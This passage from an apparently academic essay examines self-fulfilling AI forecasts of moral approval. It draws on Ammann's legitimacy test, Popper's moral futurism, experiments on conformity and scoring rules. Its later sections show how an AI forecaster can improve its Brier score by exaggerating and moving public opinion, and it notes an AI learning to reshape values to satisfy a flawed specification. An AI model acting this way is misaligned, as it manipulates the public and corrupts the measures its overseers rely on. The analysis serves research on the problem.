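The operator's reasons can't simply be that approval is good, since whether it is good is the question people are trying to answer. Ammann, in *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, proposes judging a change in people's values by how it happens instead of by which values they end up with. A change is illegitimate if the person can't determine it and correct its course, or if something significantly impedes their ability to do so.

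Two widowers might both come to approve of the grief treatment. One reads about it and talks to people who have taken it, and he could have stopped or changed his mind at any point. The other spends a year looking at a phone that shows him grateful patients and hides everyone who regrets the pills. On Ammann's account, the second man's change is suspect even if the treatment is excellent. Ammann criticizes recommendation software that steers its users for the same reason, because they take no meaningful part in the change and the ordering of the content makes the change harder for them to correct.

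A published forecast does moderately well on this test. Every reader can see the figure, doubt it and ask friends what they think, although some will not notice that it has affected them. But a reader in Case B who realizes that others are merely following the 20% forecast cannot stop approval from falling. People may each control their own opinion without anyone controlling the total, so the test, which concerns individuals, needs extending before it can be applied to a national verdict.

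A forecast that hospitals act on in secret does worse. Adults can still object to a hospital's policy, but they can't question a forecast they don't know about. Only the people who relied on the forecast could discover that it was wrong, and they see a public that has grown used to the drug. In Case B, secrecy might still leave the verdict closer to the baseline than publication would, because people can't follow a figure they haven't heard. Even then, publication would do better on Ammann's test, which measures how much control people have over a change rather than how small the change is.

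The third possibility is a forecast that people can contest before anyone acts on it. The operator would publish the 80% figure with the reaction curve, which shows that a forecast of 20% would also have come true. Critics would publish their own estimates, and hospitals would wait for the argument to develop before ordering the drug. This gives people the most control, individually and together.

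Explaining the curve to the public would probably also weaken the forecast. King and Mertens argue that a fully informed group cannot deliberately carry out a self-fulfilling prediction, because a figure no longer works as a prediction once everybody knows that somebody chose it so that publishing it would make it true. Someone who learns that the forecaster could equally have published 20% or 80% learns little about the neighbours from seeing either in a headline. The curve might therefore flatten, though this is a guess about how people would react.

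Openness doesn't remove every self-fulfilling effect. In the coma example, a poor prognosis still brings about the death even if everyone involved understands that it will lead to the withdrawal of life support. A public argument about the grief treatment could also favour whoever can afford the most advertising. Those who run the process would have to decide who gets heard, and that decision needs a justification too.

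### What the verdict is worth as evidence

A company might reply that none of this matters if 80% of adults are content in the end. Their approval seems to be some evidence that the treatment is acceptable, since many of them will have lost someone and thought about it. Its strength as evidence depends on how much more often people approve of acceptable treatments than of unacceptable ones.

Suppose that when there is no forecast, 80% of acceptable treatments win a majority and 40% of unacceptable ones do. Majority approval then doubles the odds that a treatment is acceptable. Now suppose that in a proportion λ of cases the AI's announcement secures a majority whatever the treatment is like. The odds increase by a factor of only

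[0.8(1 − λ) + λ] / [0.4(1 − λ) + λ]

If acceptable and unacceptable treatments were equally common to begin with, majority approval would have the following value as evidence:

| Proportion of all cases in which the forecast secures a majority (λ) | Factor by which approval raises the odds | Probability that an approved treatment is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 67% |
| Half | 1.29 | 56% |
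| Nine tenths | 1.04 | 51% |
| All | 1 | 50% |

How much evidence is lost depends on whether the forecast pushes people towards approval or rejection. If the announcements had guaranteed rejection in those cases, a majority in favour could arise only where the forecast had not decided the matter, and that majority would still double the odds. Approval is better evidence when people give it after hearing that hardly anyone will approve than when they go along with a favourable forecast.

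A hospital ethics committee that knew the curve in Case B and the announced figure could have worked out the verdict without learning anything more about the pills. If a safer version of the drug raised approval by four points after any forecast, the self-consistent figures of 20% and 80% would become about 25% and 85%. The choice of forecast would still change the verdict by sixty points, compared with about five for the safer drug.

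Approval that a forecast produced can still have good effects. If neighbours stop shunning a widow whom the treatment helps recover in three weeks, she loses fewer friends by taking it, so in that respect the treatment is better than it was when most people disapproved. The committee should count that as a benefit of the approval, but should not also treat the approval as independent evidence that shortening her grief was a good idea.

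### Popper on the winning side

An operator might use the predicted verdict as a reason to begin, arguing that hospitals may as well offer the treatment now because most people will accept it in five years. Even if the forecast had no effect on anyone, this argument would need the further premise that what people will come to accept is right.

Popper (1945), in *The Open Society and Its Enemies Volume 2*, rejected that premise in a chapter on the moral theory he found in Marx. He called the theory "moral futurism" and compared it with the doctrine that existing standards are always right, which amounts to saying that might is right. The futurist replaces the present with the future and holds that "coming might is right". Both views make moral criticism impossible, because the state of affairs someone might criticize sets the standard. A futurist may accuse a conservative of cowardice for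 siding with those in power, but Popper thought the conservative could return the charge, since the futurist sides with future rulers.

Popper also observed that the future can begin tomorrow or in five hundred years. The AI forecasts the moral verdict five years from now. If opinion turned against the treatment in the tenth year, moral futurism would give no reason to prefer the earlier verdict to the later one.

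Case B makes the futurist's position worse than the one Popper attacked. Popper's opponents at least thought that history was heading toward a particular outcome. In Case B, the futurist tries to find out which view is right by asking which will win, but the answer depends on what the AI announces.

People who defer to later judgment have a better reply than the futurist does. They can agree that a view's winning proves nothing and still think that later generations may know more. In five years, adults will have seen thousands of people recover in three weeks and will know whether many of them regret it. Someone in 1750 who learned that nearly everyone would come to condemn slavery ought to have taken this seriously, as a sign that later people had noticed something. This reply works only if moral knowledge can grow, which not everyone accepts. The philosopher Catherine Wilson's narrator,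 the Enquirer, begins by doubting everything she had thought about morality and then asks in what sense there has been moral progress.

If moral knowledge can grow, I think the reply succeeds against Popper, but it doesn't help the operator much. It gives a reason to respect verdicts that people reach by learning. That reason doesn't extend to verdicts they reach because of a headline, even if a pollster records 80% in both cases. An AI that defers to later judgment therefore has to predict why people will approve as well as how many will.

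Others defer to what people would think if they were better informed, even if they never are. This standard doesn't change when a forecast sways the public. But nobody could use a poll to check the AI's claim about it, and reading in a headline that well-informed people would approve might influence the public more than an ordinary forecast would.

### Silence, warnings and a vague standard

If publishing a forecast needs justification, withholding it may too. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen point out that a judge without a risk score will still form an opinion about the defendant. That opinion can lead to a harsh sentence and become self-fulfilling, and its biases are harder to examine than those of software. Partly for this reason, they do not propose a moratorium on the scores.

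Adults who hear no forecast about the grief treatment will likewise guess what others think, perhaps from the loudest campaigners, so the 45% baseline in Case B could rest on a widespread mistake about public opinion. This weakens the fifth view as a guide to action, because silence then needs justifying as much as a forecast of 20%, 50% or 80%. Supporters of the view could still expect more from an AI company than from a campaigner, arguing that the company's figure reaches more people and more of them believe it.

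Some forecasts are valuable because they defeat themselves. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* mentions that predicting a high risk of heart attack affects how a patient lives and is treated, which may prevent the attack. Suppose the AI forecasts that in five years, 80% of adults will think it acceptable for employers to require the grief treatment before granting bereavement leave. Readers are appalled, trade unions campaign against the idea, and only 30% end up accepting it. The forecast was wrong by 50 percentage points, but it may have been very useful because it prompted the opposition.

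Such a case is awkward for anyone who opposes all deliberate influence. *Performative Paternalism* (2025) discusses critics who hold that changing society is "never a legitimate purpose for a model", because scientists would be imposing their own values while claiming to follow the science. Van Basshuysen (2023), in *Austinian model evaluation*, argues that this purpose is sometimes legitimate, and that people can then judge a model partly by whether it achieves it. The employers' case partly supports van Basshuysen. But calling the forecast a warning already assumes that compulsory treatment would be bad, and an employer who disagreed would call it propaganda. The critics' worry about hidden values would then be justified unless the operator said openly what it was trying to prevent.

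Self-defeating forecasts can also do harm. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* gives the example of apparently accurate predictions that pneumonia patients are at low risk, which mislead doctors deciding on their care and so defeat themselves. King and Mertens are right that a failed forecast invites scrutiny, but scrutiny may not show why it failed. If an AI forecasts 80% approval and only 30% of people approve, they may have heeded the forecast as a warning, or the AI may never have understood them, so a poor forecaster can claim that its forecast changed people's minds.

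The most serious objection to Ammann's test is that nobody can say exactly what counts as legitimate. Carroll raises it in a comment on Ammann's essay, arguing that even a completely benevolent company would have to specify which changes in people's values are allowed. If the specification were slightly wrong, an AI trained to do well over many steps could learn to change people in ways that satisfy it but that nobody would defend.

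One could make legitimacy more measurable by telling a random sample of adults how the operator chose the forecast and then asking for their verdict again. If approval fell from 80% to 50%, much of it would have depended on people not knowing how the forecast was chosen. If it stayed at 78%, most people would at least stand by their view after learning where it came from. But people who have lived with the treatment for five years may no longer be able to imagine judging it differently, so steady approval would be weaker evidence for legitimacy than a large drop would be against it.

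Vagueness is a bigger problem for training an AI than for reviewing what its operator does. Courts have no formula for deciding whether someone unduly influenced an elderly person who changed a will. They ask what the elderly person knew and whether independent advice was available. A public body could ask similar questions about a national forecast, hear objections, and reverse its decision if it was wrong. But an AI in training would apply whatever definition it was given to millions of cases, most of which no one would review.

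## How far forecasts move people's moral judgments

The slope of the reaction curve largely determines how much influence a forecaster must justify. The important threshold is a slope of 1, because a curve can have more than one self-consistent forecast only if it is at least that steep somewhere, as in Case B. No published experiment seems to have traced the whole curve for a new moral option, but psychologists and political scientists have measured parts of it.

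### Telling people what they value

In the closest experiment, *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) told people that an AI had worked out their moral priorities, then recorded how they chose between patients for donor kidneys. The researchers had actually assigned the assessments at random, without using an AI, so a consistent difference between groups would have to come from the assessments themselves.

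The participants were US residents recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In each choice, two 40-year-old patients needed the same kidney. One would live longer with it, and the other had more dependent children. The outcome was the percentage of choices that favoured the patient who would live longer.

In the first study, 91 people made ten choices and then read an assessment saying that they cared a lot about either life expectancy (32 people) or dependents (59 people). They then made the same ten choices in a new order and chose almost exactly as before. The p-value, the chance of seeing at least this much movement toward the assessment if the assessment had no effect, was 0.30 for life expectancy and 0.54 for dependents. Chan and colleagues suspected that the first ten choices had given people a rule to stick to.

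In the later studies, the researchers therefore gave the assessment before any kidney choices, supposedly based on a short questionnaire about other features such as race. The assessment also now told participants that they cared *more* about one feature than the other. The second study had 322 participants, some of whom had to say immediately whether they agreed with the assessment. The third had 369, some of whom read that the assessment came from a test by "expert psychologists".

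| Study | Assessment | People | Choices favouring life expectancy | p-value against no assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 65 | 45% | |
| 2 | AI: life expectancy | 66 | 56% | 0.056 |
| 2 | AI: life expectancy, then "do you agree?" | 60 | 56% | 0.057 |
| 2 | AI: dependents | 64 | 40% | 0.307 |
| 2 | AI: dependents, then "do you agree?" | 67 | 49% | 0.85 |
| 3 | None | 77 | 40% | |
| 3 | AI: life expectancy | 80 | 45% | 0.15 |
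| 3 | AI: dependents | 75 | 42% | 0.67 |
| 3 | Psychologists: life expectancy | 74 | 60% | below 0.001 |
| 3 | Psychologists: dependents | 63 | 42% | 0.75 |

None of the AI assessments had a statistically significant effect at the 5% level, although those about life expectancy moved choices 5 to 11 points in the expected direction. Those attributed to psychologists moved choices 20 points, significantly more than the AI's did (p = 0.01). The difference may reflect greater trust in humans than in AI, or only the effect of the word "expert". Assessments about dependents had no clear effect from either source.

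Chan and colleagues also looked at the people who had to say whether they agreed with the AI's assessment of them. Among those told that they valued dependents, the 21 who disagreed favoured life expectancy in 81% of their choices, compared with 34% for the 46 who agreed. Among those told that they valued life expectancy, the 18 who disagreed favoured it in 19% of choices, compared with 69% for the 49 who agreed. Some of this apparent rebellion against the AI will have come from people who knew their own priorities, noticed that a random assessment had got them wrong, and chose as they would have anyway. Chan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and warn against drawing strong conclusions from it.

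These results can't be converted into a slope, because "You care more about life expectancy" contains no percentage to divide by. The statement also describes the reader's own values, not the public's verdict, so it is more like an AI telling one widow how she will judge the grief treatment than like a headline about the whole country.

### Poll figures and the slope of the curve

To estimate a slope, researchers have to give different people different numbers. Researchers did this in an American survey between November 2011 and January 2012. They asked 234 people how likely they would be to vote for three policies in a referendum: withdrawing troops from Afghanistan, signing more free trade agreements, and paying for election campaigns with public money. After some unrelated questions, participants read what percentage of Americans supposedly supported each policy, then rated their own support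 again. The researchers had picked the percentages at random between 20% and 80%, and told participants so at the end.

People's own support was 8.1 points higher when the announced figure was 80% than when it was 20%. That is about 0.14 points of support for each point in the announced figure. The last row of the table shows the estimated effect on people who had put their chance of voting for the policy at exactly 50%.

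| Policy or group | Effect of announcing 80% instead of 20% | Slope | 95% confidence interval for the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three policies | 8.1 points | 0.14 | 0.06 to 0.21 |
| Free trade | 13.5 points | 0.23 | 0.08 to 0.37 |
| Afghanistan | 6.3 points | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.24 |
| Public campaign money | 3.5 points | 0.06 | −0.08 to 0.20 |
| Undecided people, all policies | 18.8 points | 0.31 | 0.18 to 0.45 |

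Every interval lies well below 1. The overall figure is slightly below the 0.2 in Case A and far below the 2.5 in the middle of Case B. The effect was largest for free trade, probably because the issue divided both American parties and many people had no firm view on it. The estimated effect was about zero for people who were already certain how they would vote.

With slopes like these, a self-consistent forecast would stay close to the baseline. Suppose that announcing the baseline figure itself would raise approval by two points, and that approval changes linearly with the forecast. The self-consistent forecast would be 2.3 points above the baseline with a slope of 0.14, and 2.9 points above it with a slope of 0.31. A slope of 0.9 would put it 20 points above.

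The researchers fitted a straight line, which could obscure a short range of forecasts over which approval rises steeply. But suppose approval rises by only about eight points in total between forecasts of 20% and 80%, and never falls along the way. For two forecasts in that range to both come true, approval has to rise by the full distance between them, so they can be at most about eight points apart. Such a population could have two or three forecasts that come true, but 20% and 80% couldn't both be among them.

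The estimate may be too low for a new option, because people had stated their support a few minutes earlier and some will have repeated that answer to be consistent, as in the first kidney study. The survey was also small, and its questions were about policy rather than right and wrong.

Larger studies of elections don't suggest stronger reactions, and they disagree about whether polls move voters toward the leader (a bandwagon effect) or toward whoever trails (an underdog effect). In *The bandwagon effect in an online experiment with real political organisations*, Farjam (2021) let participants vote on how to divide $1,200 among political organisations. Votes for the most popular option rose by 7% on average when people saw polls. This compares seeing a poll with not seeing one, so it gives some information about the distance from the baseline but doesn't give a slope.

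*Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* (Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, 2022) describes opposite effects in two countries' elections. In Brazil in 2018, technical faults made some people vote after the first results were out, and they leaned toward the leaders. In India, states banned the publication of polls at different times, and trailing parties did better where polls were still available. The paper's own studies, of 1,007 Polish voters and of simulated elections in the United States and Europe, suggest that people who know little about politics tend to follow the leader, while those who care about fairness tend to help the loser. Because the two effects can cancel out, the national result may barely vary with the forecast even when the forecast has changed many minds.

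### Majorities and firm convictions

People's responses may not change smoothly with the forecast percentage. A newspaper is quite likely to report a forecast of 56% as "most people will accept grief drug" and a forecast of 44% as "most people will reject" it. In *Social Influences on Policy Preferences*, Furth-Matzkin and Sunstein (2018) tested statements of this kind by asking 412 Americans to assume either that most Americans supported six proposed policies or that most opposed them, and then to give their own opinions.

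| Proposed policy | Support if most Americans support it | Support if most Americans oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic enrolment in green energy | 73% | 65% |
| Automatic enrolment in a pension | 66% | 58% |
| Automatic registration as an organ donor | 56% | 43% |
| Public information about changing gender | 46% | 36% |
| Hearing the fetal heartbeat before an abortion | 31% | 29% |
| Husband's surname by default | 23% | 25% |

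The differences for the first four policies are statistically significant, and those for abortion and surnames are not. None of these differences determines a slope, because the slope depends on what percentages readers took "most support" and "most oppose" to mean. For organ donation, the 13-point difference implies a slope of 0.26 if readers assumed 75% and 25%, but 1.3 if they assumed 55% and 45%. The same answers could therefore come from a population with a gentle curve or from one with a curve that is steep around the middle.

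The results can still illustrate what would happen if opinion jumped at 50% because people noticed only which side of it a forecast fell on. For organ donation, a forecast of 43% support would come true because it tells people that most will oppose the policy, and a forecast of 56% would come true because it tells them that most will support it. For green energy, only a forecast of 73% would come true. A forecast of 65% also tells people that most will support the policy, so it would move support to 73%. When opinion is close to evenly divided, then, even a modest reaction to the word "most" can give the forecaster a choice between two correct figures, one on each side of 50%.

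Furth-Matzkin and Sunstein also looked for reactance, the tendency to move away from a position when one feels pushed toward it. They expected it from liberals and conservatives on the abortion policy, but neither group changed significantly. Moderates did seem to react against the majority, with 38% support when told most Americans opposed the policy and 23% when told most supported it, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.08) and nobody had predicted it. Even if the effect is real, a correct forecast would still be possible. Both figures are below half, so a forecast of 38% support among moderates would come true. In Case C, the forecast fails because the reaction moves approval across 50%.

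A second experiment, with 804 people, compared issues on which Americans hold strong convictions, such as abortion, with issues on which their convictions are weaker, such as fuel-efficient cars. Furth-Matzkin and Sunstein concluded that majority opinion influences people mainly where they lack firm convictions. They point to a similar pattern among federal appeals judges, whose colleagues on a panel influence them in many areas of law but not on abortion or the death penalty.

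It is hard to say which kind of subject the grief treatment would be. Nobody has an opinion about the pills yet, which suggests a slope closer to that of the undecided people in the 2011 survey. But many people have firm views about what they owe the dead, and may judge the pills by those views from the start. A religious community with fixed rules of mourning might have an almost flat curve while the rest of the country has a steeper one.

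### Verdicts on other people's quarrels

Moral judgments might be harder to move than opinions about trade. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used 135 disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each of 2,159 participants judged two disputes and rated their confidence. Some then saw what percentage of Reddit users agreed and disagreed with them, without any arguments, and all participants judged the disputes again.

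Chen and colleagues count a judgment as weakened if the person changed their verdict or became less confident. After people saw how others' verdicts were split, 15.9% of judgments weakened, compared with 5.3% in a control group that got no information about others. The rate was 27.3% among people who learned they were in the minority and 7.9% among those in the majority. Among people who had room to become more confident, 25.9% did so after seeing the split, compared with 8.6% in the control group.

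Other participants saw how certain each side sounded, and their judgments shifted too. When people saw both the split and the certainty, confidence on their own side seemed to protect them from doubt, while confidence on the other side had no clear effect. An AI that adds "and most of those who approve feel strongly about it" to its forecast could therefore move people differently from one that publishes only the percentage.

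This experiment is in some ways a better guide to the grief forecast than the policy surveys, since participants judged moral cases that were new to them. But it doesn't yield a slope either. "Weakened" mixes changed verdicts with lower confidence. The experiment also randomized who saw the split but not the split itself, so a small minority might include more people who had misread the story and might have wavered without seeing the split.

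At most 15.9% of verdicts changed after people saw the split, so on average a verdict's share can't have moved by more than about 16 points, even if every change had gone the same way. In Case B, by contrast, a forecast of 80% raises approval by 35 points.

### Conforming to a norm that has not arrived

A forecast is about the future, while most polls describe the present. Sparkman and Walton (2017), in *Dynamic Norms Promote Sustainable Behavior, Even if It Is Counternormative*, tested whether people conform to a change that is still under way. According to Stanford News (2017), some participants read that 30% of Americans were trying to eat less meat, and others read that 30% were changing and had begun to eat less of it.

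People who read that others were starting to eat less meat became more interested in eating less themselves. At a café, reading this doubled the proportion of meatless orders from 17% to 34%, according to the marketing service WARC. In another experiment, signs in student laundry rooms announced "Stanford Residents Are Changing: Now Most Use Full Loads!" Water use there was 28% lower than in a laundry room without signs, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Focusing on Changing Norms Can Spur Eco-Friendly Behavior*.

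Sparkman and Walton attribute part of the effect to "preconformity", meaning that people expected others to eat less meat in future and adjusted in advance. If this is right, it matters a good deal for the grief treatment, because an AI that forecasts 70% approval in five years states the future norm outright instead of hinting at a trend.

Later research has provided much less support. *Dynamic Norms and Food Choice* (2021) reports a direct replication with 846 British meat-eaters, using almost the same wording. Reading about the change had no effect on people's interest in eating less meat, their attitudes or their intentions. It also had no effect on how much meat they expected the British to eat in future, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would conform to a future they did expect.

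Experiments by Weikertová and colleagues in 2024 come closer to answering that. Their messages changed what people believed about the trend toward meatless diets, but not whether they wanted a meatless meal themselves (*Burdens of proof for dynamic norms interventions*). Pooling the evidence, they estimated an effect of 0.07 standard deviations. In the largest review so far, *Unpacking Dynamic Norms*, Reintgen Kamphuisen, Bouman and van der Werff (2026) combined 79 studies of environmental behaviour and found correlations between 0.03 and 0.10, which they describe as very small. Effects of that size would move approval by roughly two to eight points on a yes-or-no verdict that split people evenly, compared with the 17-point change in orders in the café experiment.

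A forecast of moral approval might have a somewhat larger effect than the average message in that review. Reintgen Kamphuisen and colleagues found larger effects when a message referred to people in general instead of a specific group, and when it described what people approve of as well as what they do. Calling a treatment acceptable is also easier than giving up meat. But messages about change over a short period worked better than those about a long one, and five years is fairly long.

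None of this research gives a slope, because both versions of the message contained the same 30%. But it suggests that people may react to the direction of change as well as the number itself. *Off the fence onto the bandwagon*, an experiment with 23,421 Dutch voters, found that plain poll results had no effect on voting intentions, while emphasis on a party's growth in the polls had a small one. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* likewise reports that voters are drawn to a party when they learn it is gaining. A forecast of 60% might therefore raise approval if people think only 40% approve today, and lower it if they think 80% do. The reaction curve would then shift with current opinion, so an AI using last year's measurement of the curve could be wrong.

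### Does it matter that the forecaster is an AI?

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports experiments in which merely believing that an AI could predict them changed what people chose. The experiments used Newcomb's paradox. Box A contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI has predicted that the player will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted that the player will take both. The contents are fixed before the player chooses, so taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking Box B alone.

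In the first experiment, 26% of people gave up a certain dollar to take only Box B when a random device had filled it, compared with 41% when an AI had supposedly filled it based on a prediction of their choice. In a larger second experiment, 15% did so with the random device and between 42% and 45% with the AI. Across both experiments, believing in the AI predictor multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39. Participants were not told how accurate the AI was, and it made no real predictions.

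A third experiment used everyday stories with the same structure, such as a job interview. People gave up the sure gain in 10.6% of cases without a predictor, 26.7% with an AI and 36.6% with a human expert. As in the kidney experiment, human experts influenced people more than the AI did, but here the AI also had a clear effect.

In the last experiment, people played five rounds and saw the results. The AI always predicted that half of them would take both boxes and that the other half would take only Box B. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado fairly call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, but the cause may be ordinary. If the AI always predicts "both", Box B is always empty, and people who take only Box B earn nothing until they learn to take both. If so, the prediction came true because it changed the rewards, which makes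 this AI more like one that stocks hospitals based on its forecast than one that publishes a figure.

These results don't show how far forecasts move moral judgments, because people chose without knowing what the AI had predicted, and their choices weren't moral judgments. The results are still relevant because they show how readily people believed an AI knew what they would do. A published forecast needs that credibility to have any effect.

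Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, compared how much an AI and a human majority influenced people's moral judgments. Participants in Russia answered dilemmas in which, for example, one person could be sacrificed to save several. Before answering, one group heard unusual answers from other people on a video call, who were all working with the researchers. A second group heard the same answers from a synthetic voice that they took for an AI, and a third heard the voice add a sentence or two of moral reasoning. The AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the human majority did, while the AI that gave only answers influenced them significantly less.

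An AI's moral opinion alone thus seems to have little influence. But a forecast of 70% approval is a claim about other people's opinions, so it may influence people the way those opinions do. One participant, explaining why the AI had not swayed them, asked, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

Experiments on AI-written text find larger or more lasting effects, but the text gives reasons along with a position. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results. Those who saw an AI summary moved toward its stance on the issue and on policy. The summaries described the issues rather than public opinion, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of showing people only a percentage.

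### What people say aloud, and what they think a week later

Venerina and colleagues asked participants to answer aloud and to write an answer on a private form. In the group that faced a human majority, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones. With the AI, the figure was 2.6% when the AI gave reasons and 0.8% when it did not. Much of the human majority's influence was therefore on what people were willing to say in front of others.

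A population may therefore have two reaction curves, one for public statements and one for private judgments. After a forecast of 80%, many people might tell a neighbour that the grief treatment is fine but still tick "unacceptable" in an anonymous poll. The public curve could then be steep, as in Case B, and the private curve nearly flat. An AI company that measured approval from social media posts would be measuring the public curve.

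Reactance may also depend on who is listening. Furth-Matzkin and Sunstein cite work by Hornsey and colleagues in which people with strong moral views said they would speak out against a hostile majority, but this defiance disappeared when the researchers gave them the chance to do so. Surveys that ask people how they would respond to an AI's forecast may therefore overstate how many would defy it.

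The verdict on the grief treatment is also five years away, while most of these experiments measured opinions within minutes. In *Conformity to the Opinions of Other People*, participants rated the attractiveness of faces, learned their peers' ratings, and rated the faces again after one day, three days, a week or three months. The peers' ratings had an effect for no more than three days. If the same is true of moral judgments, a forecast that appears once in a newspaper will no longer affect people's opinions when the verdict is measured.

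The effects of persuasion can last longer. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to make their judgments stricter or more lenient. Their judgments shifted substantially in the intended direction and had shifted further two weeks later. Judgments did not change for scenarios the chatbot discussed without trying to influence them. The sample is small, and arguing a case differs from giving a forecast. But the contrast with the faces suggests that a forecast's effect would last if the forecast gave people reasons, or started conversations in which they found their own.

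Repeating a forecast could also make its effect last. Newspapers report polls every month, and an AI could update its forecast every day. None of the experiments above exposed people to repeated forecasts for anywhere near five years.

### Influence that spreads

In a survey experiment, each person answers separately, so the result measures how someone reacts to a forecast while everyone else's opinion stays the same. In a real country, people who change their minds also influence others, so the full reaction curve should have a larger slope than the one measured in a survey.

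A simple model shows how much larger. Let s be the number of points by which approval rises for each point of forecast, and k the number by which it rises for each point of other people's actual approval. If a is the share who approve and c is a constant, then

a = c + s·p + k·a

Solving for a gives a slope of s/(1 − k), provided k is below 1. If people react to actual approval as strongly as the undecided Americans reacted to poll figures, both s and k are 0.31 and the full slope is about 0.45. The slope passes the threshold of 1 only if s and k add up to more than 1. k could be larger than a survey suggests, because someone who sees a sister recover in three weeks may well give that more weight than any percentage. But with s at 0.31, k would have to exceed 0.69 for the slope to pass 1.

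For private judgments on most subjects, the evidence supports something like Case A, perhaps with a jump near 50%, where opinion is evenly divided. The effect is least certain for options that are new to everybody, where people have little to guide them except one another's judgments. These are also the options the forecasting AI would face.

### An experiment for a new option

Researchers could measure the curve for such an option directly. They would give every participant the same description of the grief treatment and ask once whether the treatment is acceptable. Before answering, each participant would see a forecast chosen at random from 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. A separate group would see no forecast, to provide a baseline.

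With 1,000 people in each of these twelve groups, the standard error of the slope between neighbouring forecasts would be about 0.22. This would distinguish a slope of 0.2 from 1 on any ten-point stretch, but not 0.9 from 1. Extra groups at 49% and 51% would reveal a jump like the one in Case C. Other groups could read that the AI had declined to give a forecast, or see a range such as 20% to 45%, to test whether people respond to these the way Heitzig's method assumes.

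Most of these forecasts would be false, so using them would mean lying to 12,000 people about what their country will come to think. Researchers could avoid this by collecting real forecasts from many AI systems and randomly choosing which one each participant sees. But those forecasts might all fall between 50% and 70%, which would leave the rest of the curve unmeasured.

To measure influence that spreads between people, the researchers would have to randomize whole groups. They could set up a few hundred separate online communities, give each its own forecast, and let the members discuss the treatment and see one another's verdicts for several months. They could then draw the private curve from an anonymous vote at the end and the public curve from the members' posts. They would also need to repeat the forecasts in only half of the communities, to find out whether the effect of a single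 announcement fades as quickly as it did with the faces.

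## Whether an accurate predictor gains by moving the verdict

Surveys have mostly measured small slopes, but a slope of any size gives a forecaster some influence over its own score. Whether an AI gains by using that influence depends on how its forecasts are scored.

Forecasters' probabilities usually receive a Brier score, the average of (o − p)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives 0.25 as the score of a forecaster with no skill who always answers 50%. Suppose the AI has to state the probability p that an adult picked at random will call the grief treatment acceptable. If a share q of adults will, the expected score is

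q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² is the AI's squared error about the share. The term q(1 − q) comes from disagreement among adults, and it remains even if the AI gets the share right. It is 0.25 when the country is evenly divided and zero when everyone agrees. If the forecast has no effect on q, the AI can reduce only the first term, so it does best by announcing q. This is why the Brier score is a proper scoring rule.

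Once the public hears the forecast, q becomes g(p), and the AI can also improve its score by making people agree more. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a forecast honest if the forecaster expects it to be correct after announcing it. A scoring rule is strictly proper if only an honest forecast gets the best expected score when forecasts don't affect the outcome. They prove that no such rule always rewards honesty when forecasts do affect the outcome. Even when exactly one forecast would be honest, some reaction curves make a different forecast score better. They also show that if the curve is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth curves, the chance that the best-scoring forecast is honest is zero, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%.

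### Why a small exaggeration pays

In Case A, where g(p) = 0.50 + 0.20p, the expected score is 0.6p² − 0.8p + 0.5, which is lowest at p = 2/3.

| Forecast | Approval afterwards | Error term | Disagreement term | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5% (honest) | 62.5% | 0 | 0.2344 | 0.2344 |
| 66.7% (best score) | 63.3% | 0.0011 | 0.2322 | 0.2333 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.0100 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |

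If the AI exaggerates by a small amount, its error term grows with the square of that amount, while the disagreement term falls roughly in proportion to the amount itself. A small enough exaggeration therefore always pays, unless the curve is flat or the honest forecast is exactly 50%. For the Brier score, the best forecast between 0% and 100% satisfies

p − g(p) = s(p − 0.5)

where s is the slope of the curve at p. In Case A, the announced 66.7% is 16.7 points above one half, and 0.2 times 16.7 gives the error of 3.3 points. If people react against forecasts, s is negative, and the AI does best by understating the majority, which makes the majority larger.

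The predictor's incentive to move the verdict grows quickly with the slope. The next table uses slopes from the 2011 American poll experiment and assumes a straight line for which the honest forecast is 62.5%.

| Slope | Best-scoring forecast | Approval afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 (all participants) | 64.9% | 62.8% |
| 0.20 (Case A) | 66.7% | 63.3% |
| 0.31 (undecided people) | 72.7% | 65.7% |
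| 0.45 (undecided people who also influence one another) | 100% | 79.4% |

At a slope of 0.45, less than half the slope needed for several self-consistent forecasts, the AI gets its best score by announcing that everybody will approve, which is wrong by about 21 points. Oesterheld and colleagues also found sizeable errors in simulations with straight-line reactions and five possible outcomes. Across 948 randomly generated reactions, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10.

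In Case B, the expected score is 0.16 at both 20% and 80% but 0.25 at 50%. An AI that minimizes this score therefore has a reason to avoid 50%, but no reason to favor either acceptance or rejection of the treatment.

### Changing the score

The simplest remedy is to score the AI on the national share instead of on individual adults. The disagreement term then disappears, and the honest 62.5% is the best forecast in Case A. But this works only if the share follows predictably from the forecast. If chance also affects the share, the expected squared error is (p − g(p))² plus the variance of the share, and the AI gains by choosing forecasts that make the share vary less. Suppose garbled news reports randomly shift the figure people hear, typically by two points from the one announced. In Case B, approval would then typically vary by five points around a forecast of 50% but by only half a point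 around 20% or 80%, so the AI would again do better when the country's opinion is lopsided.

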